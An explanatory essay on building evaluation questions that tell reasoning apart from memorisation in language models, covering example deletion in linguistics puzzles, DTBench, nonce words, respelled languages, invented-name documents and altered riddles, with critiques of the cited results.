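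A similar ambiguity is whether a random mixture of strategies can dominate another strategy, and textbooks differ on this. Apt, in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, proves order independence in finite games for both kinds of dominance. In the first game, no mixture strictly dominates any strategy either, because each strategy is a best response, possibly tied, to some choice by the opponent. The answer is therefore the same under both definitions, and the writer doesn't need to pick one.

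Finally, answers should stay consistent when a question changes form but not substance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, checks this with a 120-question set called AA-Symmetry. The company reorders the options, swaps their labels or negates a yes-or-no question, and measures how consistent the model's probabilities remain. For the question about the analyst, a writer could ask whether every order leaves the same result, which turns each yes into a no. Another version could replace "weakly dominated" with its full definition. If a test-taker gets that version right and the original wrong, they can do the reasoning but don't know the term.

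### When the question depends on a given fact

The answer can also depend on a single fact stated in the question. *StartLux-Decision* (Kuo, 2026) introduces DecisionPivot, a benchmark of pairs of computational problems that differ in one detail which changes the answer. A program can verify the answers, so nobody has to check by hand that the detail matters. Kuo compares models that always answer at once with models that reason first when uncertain. The reasoning models scored 11.5 to 18.4 percentage points higher in *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right. This fits the idea that quick answers overlook details, but the quick models may also have noticed the detail and got the calculation wrong.

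Another approach is to delete the fact. If the question depends on it, the right response is now that there isn't enough information. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, do this with puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules of the language and translate new phrases. The puzzles are meant to contain everything the solver needs, so in principle one can trace each answer back to particular examples.

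Some examples are redundant. In a puzzle about Abawiri, a language of Western New Guinea, the solver can do without the phrase that means "the child's earth", because the phrases for "the bird's earth" and "the child's car" supply both words. Other examples contain a word that appears nowhere else.

Majmudar and Filatova find these automatically. They start with a *coverage matrix* F, a table with one row for each word and one column for each example. F(i, j) is 1 if word i appears in example j, and 0 otherwise. If a row adds up to 1, its word appears in only one example. A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. The *Question Damage Score* of example j is then the number of questions that need at least one word found only in that example:

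D_Q(j) = |{ q : some word i needed by q has F(i, j) = 1 and Σₖ F(i, k) = 1 }|

The vertical bars mean "the number of", and the sum runs over all the examples. The targeted version of each puzzle leaves out the example with the highest score. Majmudar and Filatova call a puzzle *fragile* if any of its examples scores above zero, and *robust* if none does. Of their 53 puzzles, which cover 52 languages and average 16 examples each, 46 were fragile and 7 were robust.

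### The Pali puzzle

Their main illustration is a 2013 puzzle about Pali, an ancient language related to Sanskrit. The solver gets six examples, plus the words *rājo* (king), *devo* (god) and *gāmo* (village). There are eight questions:

- Translate into English: (1a) *rājo nisīdati*; (1b) *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*.
- Translate into Pali: (2a) The minister asks the philosophers. (2b) The philosopher sits down. (2c) They sit down. (2d) The minister asks the kings. (2e) the disciple's village. (2f) The meaning of the world is god.

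The word *hoti* ("is") appears only in the third example, so its row in the coverage matrix is 0 0 1 0 0 0. Majmudar and Filatova say that deleting this example makes 1b and 2f unanswerable, and that the score therefore selects it for deletion.

But the formula gives a different result. In the table below, the fourth column shows the formula's results for the Pali words. The last column, worked out by hand from the puzzle, lists the questions that need a word stem or ending the remaining examples no longer supply.

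| | Pali | English | Damaged, by the formula | Damaged, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *mahāmatto nisīdati* | The minister sits down. | 1a, 2a, 2b, 2d | 1a, 2b, 2c |
| 2 | *mahāmattam upasamkamanti* | They visit the minister. | none | none |
| 3 | *samano tathāgato hoti* | The philosopher is enlightened. | 1b, 2b, 2f | 1b, 2f |
| 4 | *samane attham pucchanti* | They ask the philosophers the meaning. | 2a | 2a, 2d, 2f |
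| 5 | *upāsako pucchati* | The disciple asks. | 2a, 2d | 2e |
| 6 | *loko mahāmattassa* | the minister's world | none | 1b, 2e, 2f |

Removing the first example damages four questions and removing the third damages only three, so the formula would delete the first. The bigger problem is that the two columns differ for five of the six examples. The formula treats each space-separated word as indivisible, so it overcounts some losses and misses others. It counts *samano* ("philosopher") as lost when the third example is removed, although a solver can rebuild it from *samane* ("philosophers") by copying the ending of *upāsako*. It gives the last example a score of zero, although no other example contains the possessive ending *-assa*, which three questions need.

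Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge the measure is crude. They chose it because it works for all 52 languages, many of which have no reliable software for splitting words into parts. But they argue that it can only underestimate the damage, because if a word appears just once, each of its parts must also appear just once. *Samano* is a counterexample, since its stem appears again in *samane*. Some of the 46 fragile puzzles may therefore be solvable after the deletion, and some of the 7 robust ones may not be.

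### What the models did

Majmudar and Filatova gave three models each puzzle in its original form, with a random example missing, and with the targeted example missing. They told the models to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't solve from it. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the official ones, counting puzzles that a model declined as zero.

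| Model | Original | Random example deleted | Targeted example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 69.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 24.1 | 29.3 |

Human contestants averaged 48.4% on the same puzzles. The models' scores fell only slightly after the targeted deletion, and only Gemini's fall was statistically significant. Small falls are not very surprising, because the deletion leaves most questions in a puzzle unaffected. In the Pali puzzle, deleting *hoti* could affect at most two of the eight answers.

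The models rarely declined to answer. Excluding puzzles that they had also declined in the original form, GPT-5.4 declined none of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini two and Claude 21. Claude's refusals were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they had little to do with the amount of damage calculated with the formula. Because these counts are by puzzle rather than by question, we can't tell from them how often the models gave the ideal response to a damaged puzzle, which is to decline one or two questions and answer the rest.

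Majmudar and Filatova put the most stress on the result of a second test, in which they showed Gemini each original puzzle with its answers, then the altered version, and asked whether the original answers were still valid. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini answered no and had scored at least as well on the altered version as on the original. It had scored higher on the altered version in seven of these, including the Cherokee puzzle, where its score rose from 70% to 90%.

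They argue that reasoning from the remaining examples can't account for this by itself, and leave open whether the models relied on memory, knowledge of the languages or some other kind of inference. But it's unclear how much there is to explain. An equal score on the whole puzzle doesn't show that the model got the damaged questions right, and in one of the 14 ties both scores were 0%. Nor does it show that the model gave the same answers, although Majmudar and Filatova suggest that it does. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of the rises may be luck. Gemini's score also fell on 14 puzzles that it had judged still solvable, in one case from 100% to 60%. They take this as a sign that the model is easily thrown off, but it could equally be normal variation between two attempts. Running the unaltered puzzles several times would help to settle this.

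Prior knowledge explains some of the correct answers. With no examples, Gemini still got 27% of answers right, GPT-5.4 got 17% and Claude 15%. The puzzles include Welsh, Swedish and Turkish, which any large model has seen a lot of, and Gemini got every Welsh and Swedish question right both before and after the targeted deletion. A school student who has never heard any Welsh needs the deleted example, but a model that can write Welsh doesn't. Majmudar and Filatova say that their method needs tasks that prior knowledge doesn't help with, and these puzzles don't meet that condition. Disguising the language would remove some of this help. The models may also have seen the puzzles and their answers, since the Olympiad publishes them.

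The Pali puzzle shows that a model may need neither memory nor knowledge of the language to answer a question after a relevant example is removed. Gemini got seven of the eight answers right (88%) both with and without the third example, the only one that contains *hoti*. Two questions involve *hoti*, so Gemini must have got at least one of them right without that example. But the word is also printed in question 1b. A solver who knows the words for king, village and god, and has noticed that Pali verbs come last, can guess that *rājo gāmassa devo hoti* means "The king is the god of the village", and then use *hoti* in question 2f.

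A writer using this method should therefore check that the missing fact doesn't appear elsewhere in the question or in other questions on the sheet. It also helps to score the damaged questions separately, and to ask them with no examples to see how many the test-taker already knows. If removing the fact doesn't change the answers, the test-taker probably didn't need it, but this alone doesn't show where the answers came from.

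### DTBench

Checking each question by hand takes time and expertise, but it can produce good results. One of the larger attempts is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 about the model's own attitudes, which have no correct answer. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the questions, and a second expert, Emery Cooper, independently checked every answer.

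Many of the capability questions ask what a particular theory would recommend in some situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains the two main theories using Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000, and Box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only B or both boxes. A predictor that is almost never wrong has already put the million in B if it expected you to take only B, or left B empty if it expected you to take both.

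*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action that will cause the best results. Your choice can't change what is already in B, and taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more, so CDT says to take both. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news about what you will get. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only B get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so EDT says to take only B. Changing "CDT" to "EDT" in the question "What would CDT recommend?" therefore reverses the answer.

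As with strict and weak dominance, a test-taker could memorise that EDT takes one box and CDT takes two, and the remedy is the same. If the predictor is right only half the time, people who take only B get $500,000 on average, and people who take both get $501,000. Both theories then recommend taking both boxes, so the memorised rule fails for EDT. The answer now depends on the predictor's accuracy, because the two theories disagree only if it is above 50.05%.

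Another scenario in the benchmark can catch a different shortcut, the assumption that EDT always leaves the agent richer. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter about a possible scandal, which would cost $150 million. The predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay $100 million, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because an agent who has the letter and pays loses $100 million, while one who refuses loses $150 million. CDT recommends refusing, because paying doesn't prevent the scandal. An agent who would refuse gets the letter only when there is a scandal, so it never pays $100 million when there isn't one. Someone who has learned from Newcomb's problem that CDT is the greedy theory and EDT the one that gives something up might still get this question right.

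This scenario is one of the attitude questions, and the model has to say whether the agent should pay. In a transcript that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 worked through what each theory recommends, but it also named the problem's 2017 source paper, recalled its conclusion, and noted that the "expected answer" was no. The reasoning seems sound, but we can't tell how much of it the model worked out itself. Most of the benchmark's questions are original, which makes such recall less likely, though models may have seen some of them since the dataset came out in 2024.

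Cooper quotes another attitude question, in which the technical terms may not affect the answer. Alice asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about a program she has written to train an AI agent. The assistant notices that the program will make the agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. The test-taker has to decide whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a test-taker might say no because they don't think Alice needs to hear about it, and would say the same if the two theories were swapped. Cooper calls such questions "confounded" and excludes them when counting how often the model sides with EDT.

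*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. (Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.) Random guessing would score 40%, which is high enough that someone who knew half the answers and guessed the rest would get 70%. But guessing can't explain a score of 98%, which means only about eight wrong answers out of 407.

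This is good evidence that the model can tell these theories apart and apply them to written scenarios. The model is unlikely to have ignored the theories' names, because it would then have got one question wrong in every pair where CDT and EDT disagree. Even if all the questions came in such pairs, eight wrong answers could affect at most eight of about 200 pairs, so pair accuracy would still be at least about 96%. On the Winograd schemas, by contrast, scoring by pairs lowered one model's seemingly good score by ten points.

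The score is weaker evidence of what the model could do without options. Someone who can pick the right recommendation from a list may be unable to recognize that a real decision has the structure of Newcomb's problem, or to explain what is wrong with a new argument for EDT. Cooper and Oesterheld's wider index combines DTBench with tests of judging arguments and of consistency. The best model scores 73.6 out of 100 on this index, and they estimate that a perfect model would score about 91.

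A score of 98% also leaves almost no room to measure further progress, so comparing the strongest models will require harder questions. The second expert's check becomes more important as scores rise, because if 2% of the official answers were wrong, a model that understood everything would also score 98%.

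## Questions in invented or unfamiliar vocabulary

Explanations of causal and evidential decision theory have been published for decades, so a model can draw on its training data to answer DTBench's questions. A question writer can prevent this by using a *held-out term*, which the test-taker has never seen because it is new, private or invented for the test. A question can use an unfamiliar word in two ways, which test different things.

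### Knowing a word and learning one

One example comes from English contract law. After a week of careful thought, Tom promises to give Ann his old car, and Ann promises nothing in return. Is there consideration for Tom's promise? The answer is no, because in law "consideration" means something of value that one side gives in exchange for the other's promise. In a second version, Tom gives the matter no thought and promises Ann the car for £1, which she agrees to pay. The answer is now yes, because English courts don't ask whether the price is fair. Someone who takes "consideration" in its everyday sense will get both versions wrong.

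This question tests whether the test-taker already knows a specialist term. Nobody can reason their way to the legal meaning, so a wrong answer may come from someone who understands bargains well but has never studied law. Answering correctly is also weak evidence of an ability to learn, because law students and models have both read the definition many times.

To test learning, the writer has to use a new term and define it in the question. A *nonce word*, an invented word with no prior meaning, is the usual choice. (Leaving the word undefined would test something else, namely whether the test-taker admits to not knowing it.) Here is an example:

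"A bridge is *flimbly* if it has carried a load above its weight limit and has needed no repairs since. The Ash Bridge has a limit of 10 tonnes. In May, a 14-tonne lorry crossed it, and it has needed no repairs since. Is the Ash Bridge flimbly?"

The answer is yes, but the word sounds like "flimsy", so someone who skims the definition will be tempted to say no. Two more versions change the weight limit or the repairs. The last two columns show the answers of someone who reads the word as "flimsy" and someone who skims the definition and takes the word to mean "sturdy".

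| Weight limit | Repairs since May | Correct answer | "Flimsy" | "Sturdy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | none | yes | no | yes |
| 10 tonnes | in June | no | yes | no |
| 20 tonnes | none | no | no | yes |

The third version is the most useful. A bridge that carries 14 tonnes without damage may well be sturdy, but it isn't flimbly, because its limit is 20 tonnes. Only someone who applies both halves of the definition gets all three versions right.

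Brown, Mann and colleagues tried an early form of this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. They defined invented words and asked the model to use them in sentences. When told that a "Gigamuru" was a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about having one that an uncle gave as a gift and loving to play it at home. This was impressive in 2020, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned a new meaning, because the sentence would work just as well for a guitar. There was also no answer key, so a reader had to decide whether the sentence was good enough.

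### Working out a language from examples

A writer can also teach new words without defining them. The linguistics olympiad puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova deleted examples from do this with translated sentences. *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) shows one in Bangime, a language of Mali with no known relatives. In Bangime, "The person hits me" ends in *dara*, "We hit the bird" ends in *nɛdara* and "We hear you" ends in *nɛno*. The solver can infer from these that the verb comes last, that *dara* means "hit" and *no* means "hear", and that the verb takes *nɛ-* when the subject is "we".

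Most of the ten models in the study, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, correctly answered every question about Bangime except one that involved the prefix. In a puzzle about Ayutla Mixe, whose verbs carry much more grammatical information, no model got more than one answer right. All of them solved a puzzle about Engenni, whose words don't change in this way.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, when the best model scored only 38.7% on the harder puzzles in *LINGOLY*, a benchmark made from the United Kingdom's linguistics olympiad. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the then unpublished individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the official jury graded the best systems under the same rules as the human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points out of 100, which would have earned a gold medal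 and fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

The models can't have memorised these problems, but they may have known something about the five languages. Sánchez and colleagues tested this by giving nine models four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The models got 73% to 94% of questions about the languages' background right, and picked out real words of the languages 38% to 75% of the time. Models that knew more tended to solve the puzzles slightly better, but with nine models this could easily be chance.

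Sánchez and colleagues also removed the languages' names and background from the problems and ran seven models again. On average, scores did not change significantly, except on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, where the average fell from 21.0 to 15.2. One Yélî Dnye question asks for the meaning of *nkéli dnye*, which is "English language", and a model can infer from the language's name that *dnye* means "language". A writer who wants a held-out vocabulary should therefore check the title and introduction for clues, as well as the question.

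Unfamiliar words also don't prevent bluffing if the scoring is lenient. In a contest for small models, the best entry got 19.8 points from an automatic measure that gives partial credit for strings resembling the right answer, but only 5.9 from the jury, which also grades the explanations. Copying words from the puzzle can earn some of the automatic credit. In another benchmark, for example, a question involves Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua in which *kahma* means "iguana" and *kahmanama* means "your iguana", said to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which is nearly the right string but has the wrong ending. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang et al., 2025) cites this answer as a reason to give credit only for exact matches.

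### Respelling a real language

Khouja and colleagues wanted puzzles that a model could not solve through prior knowledge of the language. They respelled real languages rather than inventing new ones, which takes a lot of work. They took 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom olympiad, removed the languages' names, and swapped letters throughout the foreign text and the answers.

Random exchanges would ruin many of the puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the equivalent of "-less" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use:

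| Form of the suffix | Used after |
|---|---|
| *-sız* | a, ı |
| *-siz* | e, i |
| *-suz* | o, u |
| *-süz* | ö, ü |

So *şeker* (sugar) becomes *şekersiz* (sugar-free), and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz* (unsalted). The vowels in each row sound similar because the speaker holds the lips and tongue in similar positions. A respelling can safely swap one whole row for another, turning e and i into o and u and vice versa. The two words become *şokorsuz* and *tizsiz*, and the table still holds. But if the writer swapped only e and o, the solver would find *-siz* after o and i, and *-suz* after e and u. That pattern is no longer natural, so a solver could not predict the suffix for a vowel missing from the examples.

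Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote a separate set of rules for each puzzle. They treated letter combinations such as "sh" as single units, and left unchanged people's names and any borrowed words a solver might need to recognise. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers. Most puzzles have six respelled versions.

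The best models got about 59% on the original puzzles, but the top score on the respelled ones was 48%. GPT-5 got that score, with 81% on the easiest level and less than 31% on the hardest. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst result across each question's versions, GPT-5's score fell to 29%. Some of that drop is inevitable, because the worst of six attempts is almost always below the average. The newest models in the results date from 2025, so 48% is a poor guide to what current models would get.

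Knowledge of the languages seems to explain much of the difference. Scores fell most for widely spoken languages, by 57 to 59 percentage points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles. Khouja and colleagues also removed the examples, which should make the puzzles unsolvable. GPT-4o still got 8% of answers right with the original spelling, but only 2% after respelling. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

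The models might also have memorised answers from the olympiad's website. To check this, Khouja and colleagues obtained five puzzles from 2025 before they were published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score still fell from 25% to 15% after respelling, and GPT-4o's from 16% to 9%. Two other models' scores fell by five and two points. Five puzzles are too few for a precise estimate, but memorised answers can't explain these falls.

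### Real documents with invented names

The same idea works for questions about ordinary text. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 factual documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. They kept the sentences and the reasoning the same. In one document, a country called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and forms the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. One question is how many years passed between the two events.

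The replacements have to be consistent with each other. If fourteen casualties include nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. Events must stay in the same order, and lifespans must be realistic. An AI model drafted the questions and rules, and human annotators checked them. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction, and the work took about two hours per document. The annotators also toned down descriptions such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify the real person behind an invented name.

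Each document has twelve questions. The invented details change the answers to four of them and leave the answers to another four unchanged. The document doesn't contain the answers to the last four, and the model should say so. In each group, one question only requires copying a fact from the document, while the other three require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference. The table shows each model's accuracy on all twelve questions. The last two columns show how many percentage points each model lost on the questions whose answers change.

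| Model | Real documents | Invented details | Loss, reasoning | Loss, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
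| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

Every model's score on the reasoning questions fell by a statistically significant amount. The largest drop, which Tighidet and colleagues give in their summary, was 15.7 points, but that was for one small model, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, on questions requiring inference other than arithmetic or reasoning about time. The overall drops were much smaller, from 1.3 to 5.3 points. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop of 3.4 points raised its share of wrong answers from 4.3% to 7.7%.

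Tighidet and colleagues describe the effect as a bias in reasoning, but the last column of the table suggests that reasoning is only part of it. GPT-OSS 120B lost almost as much on questions that only required copying a fact as on reasoning questions. It may have had trouble locating facts on a page full of strange names. Claude's loss was more than twice as large on the reasoning questions as on the copying questions, which fits a reasoning bias better.

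The models' wrong answers rarely seem to come from ignoring the document and recalling the real facts. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the answers for the original document. Because invented names might give a model nothing to recall, Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. The rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2%. Recall may nevertheless have helped the models with the real documents, where the remembered fact and the fact on the page are the same.

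The main strength of this design is that it pairs documents. According to Tighidet and colleagues, an earlier benchmark asked different questions about its invented documents than about its real ones, so a difference in difficulty could have caused the whole gap in results.

### Familiar terms in new problems

A study of finite automata has this problem. A *finite automaton* is an imaginary machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 questions about definitions and basic facts, and all three models got 100%. On 90 design problems from textbooks and public websites, the models got between 84% and 90%. On 180 new problems, they got between 20.67% and 59.12% without special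 prompting.

The perfect score on definitions shows that the models didn't fail for lack of vocabulary. Shelat and colleagues also conclude that success on the published problems mainly reflects memorisation, but their own example shows why this doesn't follow. All three models solved the published problem, in which the machine must accept strings of a's and b's whose third letter from the end is a. They all failed the new problem, which uses the fourth letter from the end instead and adds the condition that "bb" must not come anywhere before an a.

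Shelat and colleagues say the two problems need similar reasoning. By a hand count, though, the smallest correct machine has 8 states for the published problem and 17 for the new one. A student who had never seen either problem would also find the new one harder. Another 120 of the new problems are long formulas that a program produced from random machines, and many have more layers of brackets than a textbook would use. The fall in scores therefore combines the effects of novelty and difficulty, and we can't tell how much each contributes.

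To separate them, a tester could compare published and new problems whose smallest machines have the same number of states. The tester could also keep a published problem and replace a and b with two unfamiliar symbols, which leaves the machine otherwise unchanged. A model that can design the machine should do equally well, apart from any trouble with the symbols.

### What else changes with the words

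Invented words can cause a language model considerable trouble because it doesn't read letter by letter. A program called a *tokeniser* first divides the text into pieces, or *tokens*. A common word is often a single token, while an unfamiliar string usually becomes several, and a split may fall in the middle of a suffix that the model needs to notice. A model could therefore do worse on new words simply because the tokeniser splits them awkwardly.

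Khouja and colleagues used Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages, to test whether scores fell because the respelled words were split into awkward pieces. They put dashes between the letters of the foreign words, or made each letter a separate token, so that original and respelled words were divided in the same way. If so, scores on the respelled puzzles should have risen. Instead, they dropped from 5.0% to 4.5% with dashes and 3.5% with single letters. But the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models, because Aya could hardly solve the puzzles in any form. It scored 8.7% on the originals, and it gave more answers in an unusable format when the letters were separated.

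Choudhary and colleagues found that marking the boundaries inside words, as in *nɛ/dara*, helped the better models. They suggest that models need tokenisers better suited to such languages. This may be right, but the marks also make the puzzle easier, because the solver no longer has to discover that *nɛ-* is a separate piece.

MemoReason has more convincing evidence that unfamiliar tokens don't fully explain the lower scores. On questions whose answers stay the same, Qwen3.5 35B's score fell from 86.5% to 82.1% when only the dates and numbers changed, even though the new dates are no more unusual as strings than the old ones. The new dates contradicted what the model may have remembered about the real people and places, which could have caused errors. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, changing only the names had a larger effect than changing only the dates and numbers.

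A writer can limit the problem by choosing nonce words carefully. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which taught models invented names for pictured objects, used only words that were exactly three tokens long. Tokenisers differ between models, so the writer should check the length for each one. Asking the same question with several nonce words also helps, because the result then doesn't depend on one awkward word.

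People also find strange words hard. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 English speakers with university degrees one of six easy puzzles, either in the original spelling or respelled. They averaged 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. Presumably none of the participants knew the languages, so the respelling didn't take away any knowledge they could have used. The 5.7-point difference is therefore an estimate of how much harder the new spelling itself made the puzzles.

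The estimate is rough, since the result is on the edge of statistical significance and guessing alone would have scored about 9%. With the respelling, people did almost 5 points better on the Warlpiri puzzle but almost 16 points worse on the Kabyle one. The model results for the same six puzzles are also unclear, because the paper gives an average fall of 8.6 points in one place and 12.8 in another. Khouja and colleagues report that models that reason before answering lost about as much as the people did, so the strange spelling might account for these models' whole loss on easy puzzles. The best control is the one Khouja and colleagues used, a group of people who know none of the original languages. A tester can then check whether models lose more than these people on the same puzzles.

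An invented term may also be just a new label for a familiar concept. If "flimbly" meant "sturdy", a test-taker could substitute the familiar word and would not have to learn anything. The substitution test for load-bearing terms can detect this. Replacing "flimbly" with "sturdy" changes the answer for the bridge with a 20-tonne limit from no to yes, but replacing "Gigamuru" with "guitar" changes nothing, which shows that "Gigamuru" is only a new label.

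Relabelling alone can also make a test-taker look worse. Tür and colleagues showed models a picture with an invented name, mixed with other captioned pictures, and then asked them to name an altered version of it. Of the 90 objects, 30 were familiar, 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and 30 were entirely new. The models used the invented names most for the new objects and least for the familiar ones. GPT-4o Mini in particular tended to keep using the ordinary names for familiar objects, such as a chair that the researchers had called a "blomwich". Children also resist a second name for something they can already name. A model that says "chair" may have understood the new name but preferred the old one, so a question should state clearly which name to use.

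In another experiment, Tür and colleagues changed the objects gradually, for example by bending them, and asked whether the invented name still applied. Both people and models accepted the name less often after changes of shape than after changes of texture. But the models kept accepting the name for pictures that people rejected. Questions about a new term should therefore include near misses like the bridge with a 20-tonne limit, because otherwise a test-taker who applies the term to everything would get full marks.

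### How long a term stays new

A held-out term is new to a model as long as that model's training data doesn't contain it, so it can be new to one model but not to the next. Once a term is public, a tester should assume that the training data of any later model may include it. Testing a company's model on an unpublished question also gives the company a copy, so the question is no longer entirely private.

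Olympiad puzzles show how quickly this can happen. A set of 48 new puzzles in very rare languages had not leaked to OpenAI's models up to GPT-4, according to its creators. GPT-4o was released after the puzzles, and when Choudhary and colleagues tested it without the examples, it correctly answered questions from seven of them. They dropped those seven, along with 22 of 45 puzzles from the United Kingdom olympiad, which are available online and include languages as common as Nepali. GPT-4o may have seen the puzzles, learned more of the languages or made some lucky guesses, but in any of these cases the puzzles no longer work as a test.

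The writer can replace the vocabulary regularly, which takes much less work than writing new questions. But changing only the word, such as "flimbly" to "drasty", may not be enough, because a model that has memorised the question can recognise the definition and repeat the old answer. The writer should also change the weight limits and repairs, so that the old answer is sometimes wrong.

LingOly-TOO changes less than this. It respells the puzzles and their answers but keeps the English sentences the same. A strong model might recognise a puzzle from its English sentences, remember the original and work out which letters have changed places. In their experiment with people, who could have looked up the solutions, Khouja and colleagues also changed some of the words. For example, they replaced the Kabyle verb for "run" with one for "steal" that follows the same pattern. Doing this for models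 as well would make the puzzles harder to recognise.

MemoReason changes the names, dates and numbers together, and a program calculates the new answers. Tighidet and colleagues made ten versions of each document and can generate more whenever the old ones leak. But the underlying templates are public and don't change, so a developer could produce thousands of practice documents from them. A model trained on these might get very good at the benchmark's 1,200 basic questions without becoming any better at reading an unfamiliar document.

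## Familiar problems with the decisive detail changed

The methods described so far try to keep memory out of a test. A question writer can also use memory by taking a problem the test-taker almost certainly knows and changing it so that the remembered answer is wrong.

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. How is this possible? His horse's name is Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday comes three days after Friday. Someone who still brings up the horse must have got it from the old riddle, since nothing in the new version suggests it.

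When someone gets one half of a new minimal pair wrong, the cause could be a cue, a guess or a slip. With an edited famous problem, the writer knows in advance what answer a test-taker who relies on memory will give, and can count how often it appears. This works best when the remembered answer is hard to guess, such as "the horse is called Friday". If it is "yes" or "no", someone guessing will give it half the time.

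### Thirty riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 pairs like this from riddles found online, changing a few words of each to remove the trick. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket too. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

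Fascendini and colleagues gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults three original and three altered riddles each, to answer on paper with no time limit. The graders accepted any answer on a list of valid answers, including some that the researchers had not originally intended.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows how many of the original riddles each model could recite almost word for word when given the opening.

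| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Average of all models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
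| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

The models did much better on the original riddles, and the people did much better on the altered ones. But the scores on the originals don't fairly compare problem-solving ability, because Fascendini and colleagues left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models could remember it.

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of their answers relied on needless invention, such as a pun or a hidden name. People made the opposite mistake less consistently, taking the question too literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to the original riddles. These figures describe only the style of the answers, so they don't show whether the models were repeating answers to the original riddles. A model might have learned only that riddles have tricks, and made up a new trick.

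To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of the originals. The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A riddle that was simply confusing would probably have been harder in both versions, so this pattern is good evidence that memory caused some of the errors.

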